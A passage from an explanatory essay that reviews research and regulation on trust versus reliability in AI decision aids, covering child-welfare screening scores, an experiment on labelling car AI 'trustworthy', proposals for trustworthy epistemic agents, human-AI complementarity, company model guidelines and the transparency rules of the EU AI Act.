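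They also argue that moral trustworthiness would not help even if engineers could build it. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment in the United States. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides, and needs to know when the score is wrong. If a person of perfect moral character produced the scores instead, the screener would be no better at telling accurate scores from inaccurate ones, because good character doesn't reveal which facts predict mistreatment.

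Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when there is no record of past performance. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful. But a system that developers have tested on cases with known outcomes has such a record, so it can come with a measure of its reliability. A screener should respond differently to a score of 18 out of 20 if the system's stated confidence in it is 80% than if it is 20%.

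Dorsch and Deroy would also like the tool to show the main fact behind its score, such as a parent's recent substance abuse charges, and how much less reliable the score would be without that fact. Dorsch and Moll recommend almost exactly the same thing, but they focus on how trustworthy the tool seems, while Dorsch and Deroy want screeners to rely on it when it is right.

A designer who simply won back screeners' trust in the screening tool would be hiding a fault, because some screeners had noticed the score changing for no obvious reason when they ran the tool again. Raising their trust might otherwise seem reasonable. According to Dorsch and Deroy, studies have found that screeners don't over-rely on the tool, because they consider things it can't account for, such as whether parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other.

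The evidence that communicating reliability is *enough* is weaker than Dorsch and Deroy suggest. They cite Zhang and colleagues as finding that confidence scores made decisions more accurate, but that experiment found no such improvement. A reliability figure can also measure the wrong thing. The screening tool, for example, predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long term, not whether a child is in danger.

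Their argument also applies only to systems trained on cases with known answers. A chatbot has no track record on many of the questions people ask it, so its users are in much the same position as someone whose partner has never cut hair.

### Calling a car's AI "trustworthy"

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the choice of word affects people's attitudes. The 478 people in the analysis read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then judged three scenarios in which AI helped a driver plan, park or steer, and answered general questions about AI in cars.

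The label made a significant difference on only two of the 13 measures. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that it would be easy to learn to use (p=.048) and that it cares about our well-being (p=.003). The label did not significantly affect how much people blamed the AI, how competent they thought it was, or whether they intended to use it.

With 13 comparisons, the first result could easily be due to chance. The second is stronger, but the guidelines for trustworthy AI included caring about ethical norms, which may have suggested the answer. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers lose nothing by calling their systems "reliable". If the second result holds, the word "trustworthy" improves people's opinion of a machine's goodwill but not of its competence.

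### Can both proposals be right?

Dorsch and Moll address the apparent conflict in a footnote, where they note that Dorsch and Deroy's argument was about moral trustworthiness and their own is about epistemic trustworthiness. This distinction makes the two positions consistent, but it protects users only if they distinguish between the two kinds of trust themselves, and the labelling experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

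The reply also fits poorly with Dorsch and Deroy's proposed rule to write "trust" only when it means something more than reliability. If epistemic trust in a machine just means relying on its information, then by that rule Dorsch and Moll should have written "reliable".

They leave open whether trying to make machines seem more trustworthy is unethical in itself, but they object that humanlike design may manipulate people's trust. The same objection applies to a reason, counterfactual or confidence percentage that would make people trust bad advice just as much. Designers could test each feature on good and bad advice and drop any that makes people follow both more often. This standard is stricter than the arithmetic above, under which an uninformative but persuasive percentage would be acceptable if the system were accurate enough.

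### What would make an AI system deserve trust?

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from trustworthiness instead. They work at Google, most of them at Google DeepMind, and are concerned with AI agents that find, produce and spread information with little human input. They think such agents should meet three requirements:

- **Competence.** An agent should meet an agreed standard in a field before people rely on it there. It should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep its knowledge consistent, so that if it learns there is a new pope, it updates what it says about the Catholic Church's views.
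- **Falsifiability.** Other people should be able to prove the agent wrong. On request, it should list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and say under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Good epistemic conduct.** The agent should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence all appear here in some form. But the test is whether the agent has these properties, not whether users perceive them, so an agent could pass and still seem untrustworthy. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the mere presence of an explanation can cause over-reliance, and suggest interfaces that let people inspect the evidence when they want to. Falsifiability will be the hardest requirement to meet for now because it depends on faithful explanations.

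### Good advice and a bad decision

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the focus on trust itself. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

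This counts as appropriate reliance by the usual measure, because the recommendation was correct and the hiker followed it. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol argue that an AI could help people choose between options, choose how to decide, or work out what their goals and options are. Trusting the AI is one way to decide. Researchers who measure only whether people trust the AI appropriately treat the goals and options as settled, and assume that there is a right answer to check against.

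That assumption is reasonable when people guess incomes from census profiles. It is less reasonable for a social worker, who might want to call the child's school before deciding whether to investigate. Benk and Sokol want people and AI to work through this kind of uncertainty together, which is part of what they mean by two-way alignment.

Dorsch and Moll's dialogue partly avoids this criticism, because the local can ask, "What if we waited an hour?" Their template sentence doesn't, because it covers only the actions the system already considers. But Benk and Sokol offer no experiment showing that their approach leads to better decisions. They also admit that judging a decision by its process is hard, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

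### Doing better together

Another approach is to judge the person and the AI as a team. They achieve complementarity if the team makes fewer errors than either would alone:

error(team) < min(error(person), error(AI))

Raising trust in every case can't achieve this, because people who always follow a system are only as accurate as it is. In the top row of the table, they would be right 90% of the time. But at least one of the person and the system is right in 97% of cases (1 − 0.3 × 0.1), so someone who knew when to follow the system could be more accurate than either alone. Li and colleagues' participants achieved this when they identified cities with a calibrated AI.

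Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is a useful idea but not a sufficient goal. Nobody can measure it without knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI in today's case. Two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. A good average can hide worse results for some groups, and a small gain may not be worth the time and effort.

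They propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working with an AI is reliable. This could help a patient or a regulator decide whether to accept the results. Their proposal also aims at trustworthiness, but of the whole process rather than the AI alone. A hospital could collect this evidence without asking its doctors how much they trust the system.

### What companies and the law require

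Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to convey no more or less confidence than it has, and to avoid flattery. Anthropic also asks that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer reflect what drives its behaviour. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to express uncertainty when this should affect what the user does, and to give constructive feedback instead of empty praise.

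These provisions are mainly meant to make models trustworthy, but some could make a model *seem* less trustworthy, since people gave lower ratings to AI systems that admitted doubt or criticised their reasoning. Anthropic's constitution also says users' trust should depend on how reliable the source is. Neither document shows how well the models follow it.

The EU's AI Act will make transparency a legal duty for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's online text, Article 13 requires that deployers (people or organisations that use a system professionally) be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and what could reduce its accuracy. Only "where applicable" must they include information that helps to explain its output, and the article doesn't mention counterfactuals or confidence in individual decisions.

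This duty also aims more at appropriate use than at trust. According to Recital 72, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it is meant to help deployers understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. The Act as a whole also aims to promote the "uptake" of trustworthy AI, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates.

Dorsch and Moll offer their approach as a way to meet the Act's transparency requirements, but they use "deployer" to mean the person making the decision. Under the Act, the term can also mean an organisation, so a council might receive clear instructions that its social workers never see.

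The duty does not apply yet. The 2026 regulation amended the Act partly because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing it were late. The page on Article 13 at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.
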